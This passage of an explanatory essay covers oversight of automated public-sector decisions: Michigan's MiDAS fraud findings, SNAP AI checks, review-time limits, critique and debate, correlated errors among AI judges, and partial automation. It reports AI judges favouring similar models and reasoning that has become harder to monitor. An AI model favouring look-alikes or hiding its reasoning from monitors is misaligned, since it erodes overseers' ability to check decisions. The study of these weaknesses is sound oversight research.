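| WISeR | Complaints, contracts and internal reports | Weeks for the delays, eight months for the internal records | Medicare and Congress |

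People made all of these discoveries without examining the inner workings of a complex model, the deepest level of access described earlier. They noticed BOSCO's refusals and WISeR's delays from outside. Anyone with both the scores and the medical records could see the racial bias in the care algorithm, though few people have both. Auditors often needed one more fact to explain a flaw, such as that the care algorithm predicted costs or that the liver score stopped counting after five years. A few pages of documentation would contain such facts, so an agency could disclose them without revealing its supplier's code.

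In nearly every case, the system's owner controlled whether errors were fixed. Amsterdam acted fastest, probably because the people who found the bias worked for the city and few people yet depended on the model. The American manufacturer cooperated with the researchers, but the outcome would have been much worse if it had ignored them and no regulator had written to it. Civio needed seven years in court to win the right to inspect the system. In Australia, the Ombudsman who criticised the home-care algorithm could only recommend an override.

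Mackenzie-Gray Scott proposes an independent British authority with powers to enforce its decisions on public-sector AI. He also suggests "sunset clauses", which would make approval for a high-risk system expire after a set time. An agency that ignored an audit would then have to defend its system again or stop using it. Without such a clause, it could carry on until somebody won a lawsuit. Renewal could become a formality, though, especially if a service has come to depend on the software.

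### Why famous cases can mislead

All of these cases became well known because someone found or suspected a problem. An audit that finds nothing rarely makes the news, and a client can keep an embarrassing report to itself. These cases would look much the same whether one public system in 20 had a serious flaw or half of them did. This is the selective labels problem again, because outsiders learn about errors only in systems that somebody examined.

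The same selection effect weakens the finding about access. Outsiders rarely see the inside of a model, so they mostly discover flaws that can be found without that access. Faults that can be found only by examining the code or the model's internals may be common but undiscovered.

A single good case can still disprove a general claim. The care algorithm shows that a model can be racially biased even if it leaves out race, and that accurate predictions can be unfair if they predict the wrong thing. Smart Check shows that a model can pass a bias test on old data and fail one on new applicants. Neither case shows how often these problems occur.

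To find out how often audits uncover serious flaws, researchers would have to choose systems without knowing whether the systems were flawed. They could draw 50 at random from the UK public sector's 1,500 or more AI contracts and audit each against criteria set in advance. If they found serious flaws in ten, the true share would probably be between about 11% and 33%. They should check a year later which flaws the agencies had fixed. Ten flawed systems would be too few to estimate precisely how often flaws are fixed, but the researchers would learn which agencies had done nothing.

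## What can be done when decisions outrun human checking?

Overrides, audits and records are useful only if somebody has the time and knowledge to examine the decisions. An agency may make more decisions than its staff have time to check, even if each one is simple, and adding reviewers would solve that problem. It may also make decisions too complex for its staff to judge even with unlimited time, and adding reviewers would not solve that.

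A clerk can compare a payslip with the income on a benefits form in a few minutes, so checking a million forms is difficult only because there are so many. Judging whether a model has correctly predicted a new pesticide's toxicity from its chemical structure may be too difficult for a team of toxicologists, even if they have only one prediction to check.

With a fixed staff, the average time available to review each decision is the total reviewing time divided by the number of decisions. Ten reviewers who each spend 30 hours a week on reviews provide 300 hours a week in total.

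| Decisions a week | Time for each |
|---|---|
| 900 | 20 minutes |
| 9,000 | 2 minutes |
| 90,000 | 12 seconds |

In all three cases the agency could truthfully say that a person reviews every decision, but in 12 seconds a reviewer can do little more than open the file and approve it.

### Michigan's automatic fraud findings

Michigan's unemployment agency introduced MiDAS, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, in October 2013. For almost two years it accused people of benefit fraud, often without any staff member looking at the case. The software was simple. It used logic trees, which are fixed sequences of rules, according to the 2023 federal appeals ruling in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute Inc* (FindLaw). When it flagged a claim, it sent the person a questionnaire. Not returning it, or choosing certain multiple-choice answers, led to a finding of fraud, which became final if the person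 did not contest it within 30 days.

One of the agency's methods spread a person's quarterly wages evenly over the quarter. Suppose a man earned $6,500 in January, lost his job and claimed benefits in February and March. Spread over 13 weeks, his wages come to $500 a week, so he appears to have worked while claiming to be unemployed.

The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency stopped making automatic fraud findings in August 2015. Its first review found that 20,965 of 22,427 findings (93%) were wrong, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017). People still quote that figure, but the full review produced a lower one, according to the agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017).

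| How the agency made the finding | Findings reviewed | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|
| By computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| By computer, then referred to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |
| All | 62,784 | 70% |

The agency said that most of the people it had cleared of fraud findings had received money they were not entitled to, but had not intended to commit fraud. This mattered because fraud carried heavy penalties. Michigan Advance's *Michigan’s use of AI to process SNAP applications draws concerns* (2026) reports that the agency demanded roughly five times what it had paid out. More than 1,000 of the accused declared bankruptcy.

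Findings that involved an investigator were about half as likely to be wrong, though investigators may have received different kinds of case. Even so, 44% of them were wrong, which is a terrible result for human review. About halfway through reviewing these cases, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency had traced 72% of the reversals to averaged wages, according to its *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). An investigator who accepts the same faulty method as the software will repeat its mistakes, however much time they have.

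Michigan could probably have afforded enough staff to check these cases properly. The agency made about 67,700 findings in 22 months, including 4,955 that people had already appealed. That is about 3,100 findings a month, which about 20 full-time staff could have checked if each took an hour. Appeals were a poor substitute because people appealed only about 7% of the findings.

### 17,500 case reads in three months

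Another Michigan agency, the Department of Health and Human Services, now uses AI to check cases in the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), which helps people on low incomes buy food. The software checks each case line by line for payment errors before the money goes out. The department says its staff remain responsible for every decision. In March 2026 its chief operating officer, David Knezek, told state senators that the software had read 17,500 cases in three months, according to Michigan Public's *ACLU of Michigan questions use of AI in assessing SNAP payments*.

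Reading 17,500 cases by hand at 20 minutes each would take about 5,800 hours, or three months of work for 12 full-time staff. The department wants to scan every case, and over 1.4 million people in Michigan receive this help. If they live in about 700,000 households, the same 12 people would have 30 seconds for each household in the same three months. The software can therefore save the department work only if staff leave most of its results unchecked.

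Knezek said that in about 1,500 reads the software had caught more than $150,000 of potential payment errors, or about $100 a read. He did not say how many of these errors turned out to be real or how many the software missed.

The department also has a reason to prefer wrongful rejections to payment errors. Under a 2025 federal law, states with payment error rates above 6% will have to pay part of the cost of SNAP benefits, and Michigan's rate was nearly 10%. The ACLU of Michigan's *Michigan’s Concerning Use of AI to Assess SNAP Applications* (2026) points out that wrongly rejecting an applicant does not count as a payment error. The department could therefore lower its payment error rate while turning away more people who qualify.

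In that letter, the ACLU asked the department for its accuracy tests, its error rates for applicants with limited English and its audit logs. It also asked whether staff can see the software's reasoning or only its output. The ACLU offers no evidence that the software has wrongly deprived anyone of benefits, but nobody can rule that out without the requested records. Federal guidance already requires states to get approval before they use machine learning to assess these benefits, and to explain how they will monitor its accuracy.

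### AI as a checker

If people have time to check only a small share of decisions, software could check the rest. Shark, who teaches public administration, argues in *AI auditing AI* that automated checkers can examine millions of outputs as they appear, without getting tired. He wants people to set the standards and interpret the results. He also warns that officials may trust "AI-certified AI" too readily, and that someone must check the auditing software too. His claim that AI auditors do not miss details is too generous, given how many AI-written medical notes in Ontario left out important details.

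An AI checker is most clearly useful when nobody would otherwise check. The Associated Press reports that the US Department of Health and Human Services will use ChatGPT and other AI tools to analyse audit reports from all 50 states. States, local governments, charities and universities must submit an audit each year if they spend at least $1 million of federal money. Gustav Chiarello, the official in charge, said each audit "lands with a thud and no one does anything about it".

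An official can check any problem the AI reports by reading the relevant page of the audit. If the AI misses a problem, the department is little worse off than when nobody read the audit. But recipients who fail to resolve problems could lose funding, so an official should confirm each reported problem before it affects anyone's money. When asked about safeguards, Chiarello said that officials were evaluating public reports rather than uncovering new information. Using public reports makes mistakes easier to dispute, but it doesn't make a model less likely to misread them.

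### Critique, debate and smaller questions

When decisions are too complex for people to check alone, the main proposal is scalable oversight, in which AI helps people judge the work. Most methods assume that checking a specific claim is easier than working out the whole answer.

In critique, one model looks for flaws in another's work and a person checks whether the flaws are real. For example, one model might classify a solvent as safe, and a second might flag that the main study tested a different substance. A regulator who could not assess the whole case can still look up which substance the study tested. This works only if the critic mentions the most important flaw, and a critic that invents flaws wastes the regulator's time. A checker could also read the reasoning that a model writes out before its answer, but this reasoning has become less dependable as evidence. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*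 reports that OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes a substantial fall in how well people can monitor its newest model through that reasoning.

In debate, two models argue for opposite answers in front of a judge who knows less than they do. The hope is that a false claim is harder to defend than to expose. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), human judges were right 41.3% of the time before a debate and 57.6% after it. A difference that large would arise by chance less than 3% of the time, but the gain on related subtopics was smaller and could easily have been chance. Judges who were very confident after a debate were more often right, which could help an agency decide which cases need a second look. But judges were still wrong in more than 40% of cases after a debate, which is far too often to rely on debate to decide who loses a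 benefit.

Replacing the human judge with a cheaper AI model would save more labour, but the evidence that this works is mixed. In the same experiments, debate made some weaker AI judges more accurate and others less accurate. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) is more optimistic about a narrower task in which the judge sees a proposed answer and a critic's argument against it. It also cites work by Engels and colleagues (2025), who tested oversight in four games, including debate and a search for harmful code. Debate was the most successful for a given gap in ability between the overseer and the overseen model, but in every game oversight worked less well as the overseen model got stronger.

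Breaking a decision into smaller questions has produced more practical results. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested this approach on debt cases that a creditor wins because the debtor never replies, so nobody disputes the creditor's documents. An AI assistant helped people check seven requirements separately, such as whether the debtor's address was right and whether the creditor had sued in time. With the assistant, precision (the share of a reviewer's findings that are right) stayed the same or rose for all seven requirements, and recall (the share found of everything a reviewer should find) stayed the same or rose for six.

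People working with the assistant were also more accurate than the assistant alone, which is unusual for human-AI teams. They may have done well because the file contained an answer to each question. Even participants without AI help rejected more of the invalid cases than the court had, so some of the benefit may come from having somebody look carefully.

This method suits most benefit decisions because the law already divides eligibility into separate conditions. It works less well for a wildfire score, because checking each feature of a house does not show whether the model weighs those features correctly.

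### When two checkers miss the same hazards

A second model adds little if it makes the same mistakes as the first. Suppose each model misses 10 of 100 real hazards. If their errors are independent, one hazard will get past both, but if the second model shares 60% of the first one's misses, six will. Testing the models separately would give the same miss rates either way, so an agency has to test them on the same cases to see how many misses they share.

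A standard measure called error consistency compares how often two models are right or wrong together with how often that would happen by chance:

(observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

In the example with six shared misses, both models are right about 86 hazards and wrong about six, so their observed agreement is 92%. The agreement expected by chance is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%. Error consistency is therefore (0.92 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82), or about 0.56. Independent models would score 0, and models with identical errors would score 1.

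*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) compared 130 language models on multiple-choice questions. It used a refined measure of how similar models' mistakes are, which also considers which wrong answer each model chose and how confident it was. More capable models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers.

Goel and colleagues also found that AI judges give higher marks to models that resemble them. A judge from the Qwen family marked 71% of a small Qwen model's written answers correct, and 67% of a larger Llama model's. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, the Qwen model got 41% right and the Llama model 51%, so an agency that relied on this judge would have chosen the worse model.

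Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* that, across 71 models, when two models both answered a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. This figure measures something different from the 60% of shared misses in the hazard example. It counts only questions that both models got wrong, so it doesn't show how often a second model catches the first one's errors.

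Kim and colleagues also simulated how shared judgements would affect job applicants. Twenty firms each used a randomly chosen language model to rank the same applicants, and each interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with about 0.3% (0.75²⁰) expected if the firms' rankings had been independent. Some of the overlap is legitimate, since a poorly qualified applicant should do badly everywhere. But if the models share a prejudice, a person wrongly rejected by one agency's system may also be rejected by the next.

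Both studies used models that are now old, but newer research has found the same problem in panels of AI judges. If *k* judges have an average correlation of *r* between their errors, their votes are worth about

*k* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

independent votes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the average correlation was 0.39, so nine judges were worth 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2. All nine were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items, when independent errors would have produced less than one such item. The ten judges in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) were worth about 3.5. Choosing models from different families, or wording their instructions differently, did not remove the shared errors.

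A second checker can still be worth having when its errors correlate with the first's. If two hazard models each missed 10% of dangers and their errors had a correlation of 0.39, the second would catch more than half of the dangers the first missed. It would still miss between four and five of every ten, while an agency that assumed the errors were independent would expect it to miss only one.

Checking a decision against a different kind of evidence would usually help more than adding another language model. *JuryProbe* (2026) proposes a way to find false claims that a panel of AI judges might agree to accept, and then to check those claims against sources. A SNAP office could similarly compare a doubtful income figure with the employer's weekly payroll. In Michigan's fraud cases, that comparison would have revealed that wages had been averaged, whereas a second program using the same quarterly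 figures could have confirmed the mistake.

### The case for not delegating

Some critics think that agencies should avoid systems they cannot check. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that agencies should use models simple enough for people to follow. One of her examples predicts that somebody will be arrested again within two years if any of these is true:

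- he is a man aged 18 to 20
- the person is 21 to 23 and has two or three earlier offences
- the person has more than three earlier offences

These rules were about as accurate as COMPAS, the secret commercial score, on data from Florida. Anyone can apply them in seconds, and a defendant can see if the court has miscounted his earlier offences. Rudin thinks simple models can usually match complex ones when the data consist of meaningful facts such as age and criminal record. That is a good reason to make suppliers prove that their complex models are more accurate, but her argument is less helpful for software that detects gasping on an emergency call.

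A model that people can follow can still be wrong. Michigan's MiDAS used simple rules, but the agency misused them. The problem was that nobody with the power to change the rules tested them before they harmed tens of thousands of people.

In *Against Predictive Optimization* (2024), Wang, Kapoor, Barocas and Narayanan object to agencies using machine learning to predict what an individual will do and then treating that person accordingly. They describe seven common flaws. One is that an accurate prediction does not show which decision would help. A score may correctly predict that a defendant will miss his court date, but it does not show whether to jail him or help him get to court. Another is that the data often measure something other than what the agency cares about, such as arrests instead of crimes. They also doubt that anyone can predict people's lives very accurately, and they argue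 that whoever wants to use such a system should have to show that these flaws don't apply.

Their argument does not cover software that makes no predictions, such as a program that checks whether a family's income is below a legal limit. Where the law requires a prediction, as in many bail decisions, rejecting the software leaves the prediction to a person, and most of the bail judges described earlier did worse than their algorithm when they overrode it. An agency can avoid the problem entirely only by deciding on a different basis, for example by giving help according to present need instead of predicted behaviour.

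### What refusing to automate costs

Slower decisions can also hurt people. Suppose 10,000 families apply for food assistance at once, and each application takes half an hour to review. Ten reviewers working a combined 300 hours a week would need almost 17 weeks, so the average family would wait about eight. Software could answer everyone the same day, but if it wrongly rejected 3% of them, 300 families would get nothing until they appealed. Some families might prefer the risk of a wrong answer to two months without food money.

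Michigan Capitol Confidential, a news service run by a free-market think tank, reported on a backlog at the unemployment agency that had used MiDAS. In December 2022, state auditors found that the agency had about 800,000 open fraud investigations and had made no payments in nearly 80% of them. Many of these claims may have been fraudulent, and applications had surged during the pandemic, so human review alone doesn't explain the backlog. But anyone with a valid unpaid claim was waiting for money meant to replace lost wages.

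The delay can be fatal in an emergency. A service that refused software like Copenhagen's because nobody could fully explain it might lose patients it could have saved. That software did better than dispatchers on recorded calls, but a later trial found no clear benefit from showing dispatchers its alerts. An agency should therefore ask for evidence that a system helps in practice before accepting this argument.

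### Ways to automate only part of the work

An agency can use software for speed and still limit the harm from its mistakes.

| Measure | Main benefit | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Random human audits | Reveal how often the system is wrong | Easily miss rare errors |
| A cap on volume | Guarantees time for each review | Makes people wait |
| Reversible decisions | Limit the harm before a correction | Some losses are permanent |
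| A manual fallback | Lets the agency switch the system off | Requires trained staff who are rarely needed |

Random audits take little work when errors are common, because a small sample is enough to reveal them. If Michigan's unemployment agency had investigated 20 random findings made by its computer system in the first month, it would probably have found that about 17 were wrong. Even at half a day per case, this would have taken one person two weeks. The investigator would have needed to contact the claimant and the employer, because rereading the file would only have repeated the wage calculation.

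A similar audit of the SNAP software would need more cases if errors are less common. If staff reread 300 random cases at 20 minutes each, the audit would take 100 hours. If they found mistakes in 15 of them, the true error rate would probably be between 3% and 8%. The sample should include cases that the software did not flag, and applications that the department rejected, since the official error rate leaves those out.

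An agency can set a cap on volume by reversing the earlier calculation and starting from the review hours it has. If a proper review takes 20 minutes and the agency has 300 hours a week, it should make no more than 900 decisions a week that need one. *READY or Not* (2026) treats human supervision as a limited resource and recommends reporting how much of it a system needs along with how reliable the system is. A supplier that promises 95% accuracy would then also have to state how many hours of review it assumed.

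The cap can be limited to decisions that might hurt somebody. If the software flags 1,400 cases in a week, staff could review 900 and keep paying the other 500 families until their cases are reviewed. The agency would make some overpayments, but stopping the payments would leave families without money because the agency is short of staff. A cap gives reviewers enough time but doesn't ensure that they use it well, since automation bias can affect even someone who has 20 minutes for a case.

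When one kind of mistake is easier to correct than another, staff can check only the decisions that risk the harder one. A dispatcher can recall an unneeded ambulance but can't recover the minutes lost by not sending one, so software could be free to raise a call's urgency but need a dispatcher's approval to lower it. Similarly, a benefits agency could let software approve applications and leave refusals and penalties to staff. Random audits would show whether too many ineligible people were getting through. This approach fails when every approval takes something from somebody else, as when ambulances are scarce.

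Refunds only partly reverse the harm of wrongly collecting money. By August 2017 Michigan's unemployment agency was refunding $20.8 million, but MIRS News Service's *UIA to refund $20.8M after nearly 70% fraud cases overturned* (2017) reports complaints that the refunds did not cover late-payment charges or court costs. A refund also does not undo a bankruptcy. The agency could have avoided much of this harm by not collecting money until a person had confirmed the fraud.

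A manual fallback makes it realistic to stop a faulty system. Michigan had one in 2015, when it gave fraud decisions back to trained staff. An agency that has dismissed its trained staff may have to choose between a system it no longer trusts and no service. To stay in practice, staff could decide a few cases every week without the software, which would also give the agency independent decisions to compare with the software's. An agency that has cut its staff from 200 to 20 could still process only about a tenth of its cases by hand, so it should decide in advance which cases to put first.
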